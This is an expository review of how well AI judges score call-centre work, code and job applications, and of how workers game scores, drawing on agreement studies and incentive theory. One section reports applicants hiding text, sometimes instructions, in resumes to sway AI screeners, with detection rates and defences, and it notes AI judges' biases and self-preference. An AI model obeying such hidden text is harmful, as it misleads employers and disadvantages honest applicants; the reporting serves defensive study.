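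The models were more accurate when they gave their answers a high probability. When Laskar and colleagues kept only answers with a probability of at least 90%, three decision models were 91–96% accurate on the two yes-or-no tasks. An employer could accept those answers and send the rest to a person. How much work this saves depends on how many answers meet the threshold. On a harder task, choosing one of 30 labels for the outcome of a call, four leading decision models met it on only 14–28% of calls.

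McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* estimates that largely automated quality assurance could be more than 90% accurate, compared with 70–80% for manual scoring, and reports that one financial services company has already passed 90% on its main quality measures. McKinsey doesn't explain whose answers it counted as correct. Measuring the accuracy of human evaluators requires a more trusted set of answers, perhaps from senior staff who reviewed the same calls. Dialpad's overall results fall a little short of McKinsey's 90% figure, but they come from different calls and questions, so they don't refute it.

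If a judge is right on 88% of questions and its errors are independent, 47% of calls scored on a five-question form will have at least one wrong answer. At 90% accuracy, 41% will. The share is lower if the errors cluster on difficult calls, but then most of them will affect the workers who handle those calls.

The labels are the main weakness of the Dialpad study. They came from the company's stored records, and Laskar and colleagues say the process that produced them is undocumented. Wrong labels may explain some of the mismatches, and the model may have matched other labels only by making the same mistake. The study also didn't measure what happened to the customers afterwards.

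### Code

Agreement with human raters on code varies widely with the task. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had two people score 450 AI-written answers from 1 to 5. The tasks were translating code between programming languages, writing code and summarizing code in words. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It also includes the best of the older automatic measures, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer.

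| Task | Between the two people | Best AI judge with the people's average | Best wording comparison with the people's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating code | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Writing code | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Summarizing code | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The AI judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other on translation, but they were practically unusable on summaries, where a crude comparison of wording did better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judges failed to detect when a "summary" explained the code line by line. The comparison with people also slightly favors the judges, because an average of two people's scores contains less random error than one person's and is therefore easier to correlate with.

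The results are worse when the labels come from developers at work. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used choices that developers had made between two AI suggestions. They showed each pair to 13 judges in both orders and discarded the cases in which a judge's choice changed with the order. On the remaining cases, the best judge matched the developer 68% of the time for automatic code completions, 67% for chat answers and 56% for edits to existing code, compared with 50% for guessing.

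Other human annotators didn't always agree with the developers either. On 30 examples of each kind, their majority view matched the developer's choice for 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. These samples are small, and all the AI judges were from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between people and current models may be smaller.

Mittal and colleagues also estimated which qualities influenced the judges and the developers, using a method much like policy capturing. For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear. In chats, judges preferred longer explanations and developers shorter ones. A developer knows her team's conventions and how the new lines will read in the rest of the file, and the judge may not. But she may also pick the shorter answer because she is in a hurry, so her choice isn't always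 the better one.

Newer studies of code review suggest that AI judges do better with specific questions. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), AI judges either gave comments a general score for quality or checked whether they identified known defects. Agreement with people was 0.55–0.60 for the general score and 0.67–0.73 for the defect check, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), 18 judges each counted one kind of problem in a piece of code, and the correlations with human counts ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. Dividing a rubric into narrow questions therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement on each of them.

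*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) reports some of the best results. Its judge agreed perfectly with people on whether review comments were civil. Kappa for the other criteria ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, except for clarity, where it was 0.64. Most disagreements over clarity were small, and weighted kappa was 0.97.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses a more demanding test of whether a judge can replace people who label review comments as useful or not. The judge must match the other annotators at least as well as each of three human annotators does, with an allowance in its favour because it is cheaper. The judge passed this test against none of the three with an allowance of 0.2 or less, two with 0.3, and all three with 0.5. The annotators, who were experienced software engineers, found the labelling complex and slow.

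Almost all of this research concerns code or comments written by AI. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of AI judges in software engineering, 27 of which involved judging generated code. Far less is known about how well AI judges assess an engineer's work over a quarter, including the helpful reviews and abandoned experiments that never appear in the final code.

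### Job applications

Comparisons with real recruiters are scarce, partly because companies rarely publish applications with their decisions on them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings of 736 real applicants correlated only weakly with those of human recruiters. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and had no examples of the recruiters' decisions to learn from, so a current model with a detailed rubric could do better.

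Researchers can do without recruiters by constructing resumes so that they know which candidate is better qualified. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) took this approach and found that many models did not consistently choose the better candidate, or reliably decline to choose when two candidates were equally qualified.

This method replaces the recruiters' opinions with the researchers' assumptions about what makes a resume better. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) checked such assumptions with human experts. The researchers removed a required qualification from a resume or added a preferred one, highlighted the change and asked the experts to compare the two versions. The experts' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the intended order. That is clearly better than chance, but some experts disagreed with the intended order even when the only difference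 between the versions was highlighted.

A third approach uses AI judges to create the labels. In *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) tested small models on Japanese graduates' applications and treated other models' verdicts as the ground truth. The result depended on which verdicts they used. Qwen3-8B, one of the small models, did better than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini against one set and slightly worse against the others. A good result on such a test shows that one model can match another's verdicts, but recruiters might disagree with both.

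### Agreement between AI judges

Models tend to agree with each other more than they agree with people, so an employer who checks one AI judge with another, or trusts a verdict because several models reached it, may overestimate how well the verdict matches human judgment. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), three language models classified the reasons for changes to code. Their kappas were 0.69 to 0.71 against 618 human labels and 0.84 against each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same pattern on all seven sets of graded scores it examined.

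Models may agree because they learned from similar text and make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models score how well resumes fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human scores from the models' scores. The differences were correlated across models. A second model therefore catches fewer of the first one's mistakes than an equally skilled independent reader would.

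Rewriting a scoring guide can make AI judges agree more with each other without bringing their scores closer to human ones. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified the wording of three scoring guides without seeing any human labels. The five judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. The model had resolved the ambiguities in a way that fit how other models tend to read such wording, which may differ from what the people who wrote the guides meant.

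### How far human raters agree

Human raters disagree with one another, which limits what any comparison with them can show. Psychologists measure interrater reliability as the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. For many years the usual estimate was only about 0.52. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings* traces this figure to meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) from the 1990s and 2000.

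Later estimates vary with how the ratings were collected. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) estimated reliability at 0.61 for ratings collected by researchers and 0.45 for those collected by companies for administrative purposes. The lower figure is more relevant to an employer that checks an AI judge against its old performance reviews. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, were more optimistic about ratings collected under the best conditions.

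The most recent of these meta-analyses, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), found a reliability of 0.68 for non-managerial jobs. It pooled 132 independent samples with a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the result. It recommends using figures for the particular job or workplace instead of one average for all jobs.

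These numbers limit how closely even a perfect judge could match a supervisor's ratings. If supervisors' errors are independent, a judge that measured performance without error would correlate with one supervisor's ratings at the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is 0.82 when reliability is 0.68 and 0.67 when it is 0.45. In the second case, a judge with a correlation of 0.9 would have to reproduce some of that supervisor's errors. The limit may be higher for call-centre forms, because two people will more easily agree on whether a worker gave her name than on how well she has performed all year.

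The same problem arises with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a human evaluator is right about 85% of calls and an AI judge is right about 95%, with independent errors. They will agree on only 81.5% of calls. A second AI judge that copies all the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistakes, will agree with the evaluator on 100% of calls but be right about only 85%. An employer that selects judges by agreement will therefore choose the second judge over the more accurate one.

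A supplier can't dismiss every disagreement as human error. An evaluator who listened to the recording may have heard sarcasm that doesn't show in the transcript. Some questions also have more than one reasonable answer, and a form that allows only one makes the others look wrong. A sensible first step is to have two people score the same calls separately. If they agree with each other on 80% of calls, an AI judge that agrees with each of them on 80% is doing about as well as a colleague by this measure.

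Averaging several people's ratings makes the labels more reliable. When one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the standard formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for the average of two supervisors and 0.81 for the average of four. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If all four supervisors mark down workers with foreign accents, those workers' average ratings will also be too low. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether those workers' customers had to call again.

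## When fitting the rubric is good work and when it is gaming

When an employer tests an AI judge on old calls, the workers on those calls had no reason to try to score well with it. Once the scores affect pay, workers will adjust to them, and not every adjustment is a problem.

Suppose Monica learns that her evaluation form has a question about explaining the next steps. She might study the company's procedures and explain them better, which is real improvement. She might also start saying aloud what she used to do silently, such as checking the customer's account, so that the transcript shows it. Her work is no better, but this adaptation is harmless because it takes almost no effort and corrects a score that was too low. Or she might game the question by ending every call with "so now you know exactly what to do next", whether or not the customer does.

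That last response is gaming, which means raising one's score without a matching gain in what the employer values. It isn't gaming if a worker's score rises only because the judge now gives credit for good work it had missed. Similarly, a job applicant who lists a programming language she can't use is gaming, but one who learns the language or rewords her real experience to match the advertisement is not. A transcript or resume may not show which of these happened, because the words can be identical.

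Workers can game a measure without being dishonest. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little and usually kept quiet when they received too much, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also concludes that the company hoped for performance but rewarded attendance. It gave outstanding workers a 5% raise and above-average workers, which meant nearly everyone else, 4%, but a worker with three absences or late arrivals in six months lost the whole raise.

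He blames such schemes partly on managers' fondness for simple, "objective" measures and easily visible behaviour. He also blames hypocrisy, because sometimes the employer is getting the behaviour it really wants, whatever it says in public. In that case, a worker who follows the rewards instead of the official values is not gaming.

Gaming can also involve diverting effort to whatever is easily measured, exploiting the rules of classification, or changing the timing of actions to get a temporary reward (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*). In a sales team, these could mean neglecting existing customers to make more calls, recording a renewal as a new sale, or holding back a deal until the next quarter.

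### Jobs with several tasks

Linking pay to a score makes people work harder, but it also directs their attention to what the score measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test results. Critics feared that teachers would stop developing students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills on the test.

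Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. Time spent on one is taken from the other, so with any bonus for speed, the builder puts no effort into care. A builder on a fixed wage will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks. The result depends on people doing some work without a bonus, and on the two tasks competing completely for the builder's attention. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help both.

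For a call centre, the unmeasured task might be giving correct advice, which an AI judge often can't check from a transcript. A bonus for greetings and tone could then make the advice worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Some workers might then handle simple balance enquiries for a bonus while others handle disputes on a fixed salary. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) propose a different remedy for managers, which is to hire people who already care about whatever the company measures badly, then tie their pay strongly to what it measures well.

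### What a distorted score costs

The economist George Baker modelled how much an employer loses by paying for a measure that differs from its goal. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version with two tasks:

- The worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, a = (a₁, a₂).
- The work is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the employer, where f₁ and f₂ are the value of a unit of effort on each task.
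- The score is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the points that a unit of effort earns.
- Effort costs the worker |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last.
- Pay is a fixed salary plus b for each point.

Luck also affects the value and the score, but it averages out, so a worker who doesn't mind risk can ignore it. She chooses her efforts to maximize b(g·a) − |a|²/2. A little more effort on the first task adds bg₁ per unit to her average pay and a₁ per unit to the burden of the work, so she stops when a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂, so a = bg. A higher rate of pay makes her do more of everything in the same proportions, which depend only on the score.

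The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. Pay drops out because it only moves money from one side to the other. Substituting a = bg gives

surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

which is highest when b = f·g/|g|². At that rate the surplus is (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the employer could pay for value directly, the worker would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the ideal surplus that survives:

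(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g when both are drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, nothing is lost, and if they are at right angles, paying for the score achieves nothing.

A call-centre worker, for example, can put effort into solving the customer's problem or into saying approved phrases. Only solutions have value, so f = (1, 0), but the form gives 0.6 points per unit of effort on solutions and 0.8 per unit on phrases, so g = (0.6, 0.8). The angle between f and g is about 53 degrees, and 0.6² = 36% of the ideal surplus remains.

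| Pay per point | Effort on solving | Effort on phrases | Score | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 (best rate) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Ideal (pay for value) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

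Raising the rate from 0.6 to 1 increases the score by two thirds and cuts the surplus by almost half. The employer eventually bears that loss, because it has to pay workers enough to accept the extra effort. The ideal worker, who puts no effort into the phrases, scores 0.60, the same as a worker who produces about a third as much value. If the employer rewrote the form so that g = (0.8, 0.6), the surplus would be 64% of the ideal.

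The 36% figure also assumes that the two efforts don't affect each other. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives the cos²θ formula and shows that it fails when efforts interact. In the call-centre example, if saying the phrases gets in the way of solving problems and adds a term of 0.5a₁a₂ to the cost of effort, the surviving share falls to about 10%. If the phrases help the worker organize the call and the added term is −0.5a₁a₂, the share rises to about 68%. To tell how distorting a rubric is, an employer therefore has to know how the tasks affect each other as well as how the rubric compares with the goal.

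### Valid before pay depends on it, invalid after

Suppose Ana puts 0.8 units of effort into solving problems and 0.4 into phrases, while Ben puts in 0.4 and 0.2. On the form above, Ana scores 0.80 and Ben 0.40, which is the right order. When the company introduces a bonus, Ben raises his effort on phrases to 0.9. He now scores 0.96 and overtakes Ana, though neither of them solves any more problems than before. The form hasn't changed and the judge may be applying it perfectly, but the score was valid only while the good workers were also the ones who used the phrases.

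This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes as the principle that a proxy stops being a useful measure once it becomes a goal in itself. Baker's model suggests a narrower version, in which a score remains useful even when pay depends on it, provided it rewards the right efforts in the right proportions.

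A high correlation between the score and the employer's goal doesn't guarantee that raising the score serves the goal. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and its company's share price, which may move together because the business cycle affects both, even though a manager can raise this year's earnings by neglecting the future. Similarly, call scores and customer satisfaction might both drop whenever the company's website fails. That would raise the correlation, but a worker who chases a higher score still might not satisfy more customers.

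Keeping scores out of the bonus formula does not always remove the incentive to game them. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, note that teachers can have a reason to teach to the test even when no bonus depends on it, because good results may bring a later raise or a better class. A call-centre worker who thinks "coaching" scores will influence promotions has the same kind of incentive. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, concludes that it is difficult to use one assessment system both to reward teachers and to measure what students have learned. For the same reason, an employer could check its evaluation form against a second, differently worded one that has no consequences for anyone.

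Scoring every call may make the problem worse. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's single-period version of the model, the best rate for workers who dislike risk is b = f·g/(|g|² + rσ²), where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk and σ² is the variance that luck adds to the score. A score based on five calls depends heavily on luck, so the employer should pay little for it. In the call-centre example, the best rate is 0.3 if rσ² is 1, and it approaches 0.6 as the luck averages out over hundreds of calls. Effort on phrases then rises from 0.24 to nearly 0.48.

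Effort on solving also doubles, and the employer gains overall, provided it knows how distorted the score is. But it may mistake a steadier score for a more valid one and pay 1 per point. Frequent scoring also lets workers learn quickly what raises their scores. If the bonus depends on reaching a monthly average, a worker who can see her running total knows when more effort will no longer raise her bonus. On the other hand, when every call is scored, workers can no longer limit good behavior to times when a supervisor is likely to be listening. These are predictions from theory, and the size of the effects depends on how employers set pay.

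### Making real work the easiest way to score

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask when an evaluator who sees only the results of people's effort can get them to choose the right kind of effort. In their example, a student can raise both test and homework marks by studying, or raise just one by cheating on the test or copying the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds three points to one. Either shortcut raises its one mark faster than studying does. But adding two points to both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so studying can still be the best choice.

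Whether a grading scheme encourages studying or cheating can depend on its weights. Suppose a student's grade is a weighted average of test and homework scores, which rise in proportion to effort. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points to that score alone. Studying then raises the grade most as long as each weight is between one third and two thirds. If the shortcuts added 5 points an hour, however, a student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes by spending 24 on each shortcut, and no weights could make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any scoring rule that never penalizes better results can encourage the desired effort, a weighted sum can too.

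A call-centre form could use this idea by asking both whether the customer confirmed that the problem was solved and whether the worker's advice fitted company policy. Pressing the customer for an "okay" helps only with the first question, and reciting policy helps only with the second, but finding the right answer helps with both. Adding questions will not help if one trick improves the answers to all of them. If an AI judge gave confident-sounding workers higher marks on every criterion, sounding confident could take less effort than solving the problem, however the criteria were weighted.

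The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into results and that workers respond perfectly to the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to people who don't fully understand how they are scored, as is usually the case for workers judged by an AI.

### Secret or published criteria

Some employers might prefer to keep the scoring weights secret, on the grounds that people can't game what they don't know. Kleinberg and Raghavan reply that information leaks out through the decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works over outsiders who don't. AI scoring probably speeds up the leak, because workers who receive dozens of scores a day can compare them and estimate the weights, much as researchers use policy capturing to estimate the weights behind a manager's ratings.

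Defenders of secrecy also argue that people who are unsure what will count will do everything properly. Jeremy Bentham argued this about civil service examinations in 1830, as did Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood about English hospitals in 2004. Bevan and Hood compared unpredictable assessment to an unseen exam, where the safest preparation is to study the whole syllabus. Ederer and colleagues test the idea in a model where a worker has two tasks and only she knows which is easier for her. If she knows how much each task will count, she concentrates too much on the easier one. If the employer will choose at random between two sets of weights for the tasks, a worker who dislikes risk protects herself by doing some of both.

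Keeping workers uncertain about the weights works only if the worker knows something the employer doesn't about how hard the tasks are for her, she dislikes risk enough to spread her effort, and the employer needs both tasks done. Otherwise some open scheme does better, because workers want higher pay to accept the uncertainty. The worker in the model also knows the two tasks and the possible weights, just as a student facing an unseen exam still has the syllabus. The argument therefore supports hiding the weights, or which questions will count, more than it supports hiding the criteria. And if one of the criteria is worthless, like the approved phrases, uncertainty will make workers put effort into it in case it counts.

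Secrecy also does harm if it prevents some useful responses. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that, with randomized scoring rules, the interests of the two sides partly coincide, so an evaluator who hides the rule gives up some control over how people respond. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) describes another benefit of openness. When a rule is public, weaker candidates copy the superficial features that used to set stronger ones apart. With that gap closed, they may find it worthwhile to compete on the feature that matters, and stronger candidates then have to work harder on it too. This happens only if the stronger candidates' advantage on that feature is small.

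The case for publishing criteria rests mainly on the premise that doing so invites gaming only where the criteria differ from the employer's goal. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that significant gaming usually requires a weak proxy, because a faithful one has some causal connection to what the employer wants, so workers score well on it by doing the work. In Baker's terms, publishing g (how actions affect the score) does no harm if it points in the same direction as f (how actions affect the employer's goal).

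With an AI judge, though, g also depends on the model's own tendencies. Gemini, for example, gave lower scores to freelancers who asked for less money. Workers may discover such tendencies before the employer does, and keeping the rubric secret doesn't prevent that.

Withholding scoring details also harms workers in ways that these models mostly leave out. A worker who doesn't know that she lost 40 points for an unresolved problem can't learn to resolve such problems or object that the judge misread the call. EU law also limits how much an employer may withhold.

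An employer can keep some unpredictability without hiding the criteria. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* suggests disclosing the most easily gamed details to an auditor or oversight body. *Pay for Percentile* proposes rewarding teachers by how their students rank on a completely new test each time, so that no version is worth teaching to. An employer could publish every criterion and its usual weight, vary the exact questions from month to month, and show workers the questions afterwards with their scores. That seems better than secrecy for most call-centre forms, since a worker can prepare only by doing the whole job and can still check the result. It does not fix a form that gives more points for using certain phrases than for solving the caller's problem.

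## What workers and applicants have been found to do

Economic models predict that people will adjust their behaviour to whatever earns points, but employers can't use them to work out how many people will do so or in what way. Researchers have measured this in hiring and software development, where applications and code leave detailed records. The evidence from call centres is much weaker. In many cases people were responding to something simpler than an AI judge, such as a target for how many code changes they made or how many questions they asked a chatbot.

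### Hidden text in resumes

An applicant can hide text in a resume file so that screening software reads it but a person looking at the page doesn't see it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, their term for trying to change a language model's output by placing text in material the model will read. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for it in 196,682 real resumes from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the research. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

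In more than 90% of the flagged resumes, the hidden text only added content, most often a list of skills, and gave the software no instructions. Applicants were already hiding text like this in 2019, before many employers screened resumes with language models, so much of it was probably meant for older software that searches for keywords.

Hiding text in resumes became more common in 2024 and then less so. Among resumes from several employers' application systems, the share with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share fell similarly, from around 1.5% to 1.0%, among resumes from hireEZ's own candidate-matching product, which go back only to July 2024. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test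 either explanation. They estimate that the number of resumes with hidden text in the matching product still grew, because the total number of resumes grew faster than the share fell.

The 1% figure depends on how well the detector works. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, ran both on 62,029 resumes and checked samples by hand. They checked 100 resumes that both detectors had flagged and confirmed deliberate hidden text in all of them. Among the checked resumes that only one detector had flagged, they confirmed it in about half to three-fifths. Overall, they estimated that 86.1% of the flags from the detector behind the 1% figure were correct, compared with 92.7% for the other detector. Removing the false alarms would lower the estimate from 1% to about 0.9%.

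The detectors may also have missed some cases. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 resumes that neither detector had flagged, but with a sample of that size, up to about 3% of unflagged resumes could still contain it. The real share of resumes with hidden text is therefore unlikely to be much below 1% and could be several times higher.

Hidden text in a resume isn't always an attempt to game the software. An applicant is gaming it if she hides a claim to a skill she lacks or an instruction to rate her highly. If she hides a list of skills she really has, she is concealing something from the human reader, but any rise in her score reflects real ability. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the hidden claims were true. They also had no data on who got interviews, so their study measures how often people try to influence the software, not how often they succeed. *Prompt Injection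 in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment with invented resumes, that the advantage from adding such text faded as more applicants did the same.

Standard defences against prompt injection work badly here because they mostly look for instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried three on a test set of 10,000 resumes, 100 of which had hidden text. Two of the tools each found seven cases or fewer, and the third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the resumes without hidden text. hireEZ has since added both of the new detectors to its product, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how this has affected hiring. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that keeping an applicant's text separate from the employer's instructions stopped the attacks in a small test with a simulated screener. An employer could also give the AI judge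 only the text that a human reader can see. None of these measures would catch a false claim in the visible text.

### Cover letters once AI could write them

Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a cover letter written for a particular job, because it took effort to write. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where workers apply for small jobs by sending a short proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

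Galdin and Silbert used a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to measure how well each proposal fitted its job. The model answered nine questions about each proposal. Five of them, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job and understood its goal. Total scores could range from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were no further from a human reader's than two human readers' scores were from each other.

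The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the months after late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score for tailoring | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating, per extra point | +1.6 percentage points | +0.3 percentage points (not clearly different from zero) |

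The last row matters most for an employer that uses an AI judge. The model and its questions were the same for both periods. Proposals scored higher in the later period, but a high score no longer helped to predict who would do the job well. The smaller number of hired workers in the later data (1,659 against 8,185) doesn't explain this result, because the margin of error excludes an effect as large as the earlier one.

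Galdin and Silbert trace the change to effort. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were more likely to complete the job successfully. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the tailoring score, and the more time workers spent on them, the lower they scored. Time spent still predicted success on the job, but employers couldn't see how long workers had spent.

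Some of this meets the definition of gaming. A careless worker who clicks the button gets a higher score for tailoring and is no more likely to finish the job. But a skilled programmer who writes poor English might use the same tool to explain a good plan clearly, and she would deserve her higher score. Neither a researcher with this data nor an employer with only the proposals could tell these two workers apart. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the shortcut had become so easy that rewarding a tailored proposal no longer encouraged the effort that used to go into one.

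Employers on the site responded by paying less attention to the proposals. Before ChatGPT, three extra points of tailoring went with a 30–40% higher chance of getting the job, and the increase later fell to about 10%. Paying less attention protected employers from being misled, but it didn't give them another way to recognise good workers. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and used it to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

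An AI judge will not make this adjustment by itself. If its rubric gives 20 points for a tailored letter, it will keep giving them until somebody checks whether the letters still predict anything. The problem could be worse if the judge also shows self-preference, rating text it wrote above equally good text from people or other models.

### More code, but how much more value?

Software companies have long counted commits and pull requests because they are easy to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company that made one of these counts a public target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineering department to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is merged when its changes go into the product.) By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting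 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

The easiest way to game such a target is to split one change into several, so the researchers looked for signs of this and of other ways to raise the count without producing more:

- The count barely moved when the target was announced. It rose as each developer began to use AI tools and gained experience with them.
- Pull requests got larger, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made them smaller.
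- The number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the extra pull requests were not mainly routine upkeep.
- Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

These checks are good evidence against splitting, but weaker evidence against padding done with AI. A developer who lets an AI tool build features nobody needs would also produce larger pull requests, label them as features and make more of them as her skill with the tool grew. The additional bug fixes might have repaired faults in the new AI-written code. He and colleagues acknowledge that the checks "do not show the value of the added code". The target applied to the whole department, so it is also unclear how strongly it affected any one engineer.

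The clearest downside was in code review, which was not part of the target. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers handled much of what people no longer reviewed. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, a reversal is only one sign of a bad change, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

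This looks like the pattern the distortion model predicts, in which effort moves towards the task that earns points, but a simpler explanation is that reviewers had twice as many pull requests each and ran out of time. Either way, an employer that looked only at the target would have recorded a success and missed the change in who was checking its code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of the work, closer to the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

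| What is counted | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not increased in any. A larger share of new apps now does not reach even a modest number of users.

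They attribute the gap to the fact that AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release, which limits how much gets finished. They don't attribute it to gaming. The figures on app use could reflect poor apps, or just the time customers take to discover new ones. The study mostly covers public projects, so software that companies build for their own use may show a different pattern.

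This gap can distort workers' scores even if nobody games the measure. An employer that scored engineers by lines of code, one of the measures in Rippling's Talent Signal, could see scores rise many times over while the amount of finished software rose by 30%. It might also rank an engineer who adopted AI tools early far above an equally useful colleague who adopted them late. He and colleagues recommend pairing a count of pull requests with targets for how many of them people review and how thoroughly. They didn't test that remedy, and staff could meet a target for the number of reviews by approving changes without reading them.

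### Grading staff on their use of AI

Some employers now also measure how much their staff use AI. Meta made AI use a formal part of performance reviews in 2026, and it can affect promotions and bonuses (Abdullahi, 2026, *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*). Managers are supposed to assess how well people use the tools to speed up work and improve code, which is closer to the company's goal than how much they use them.

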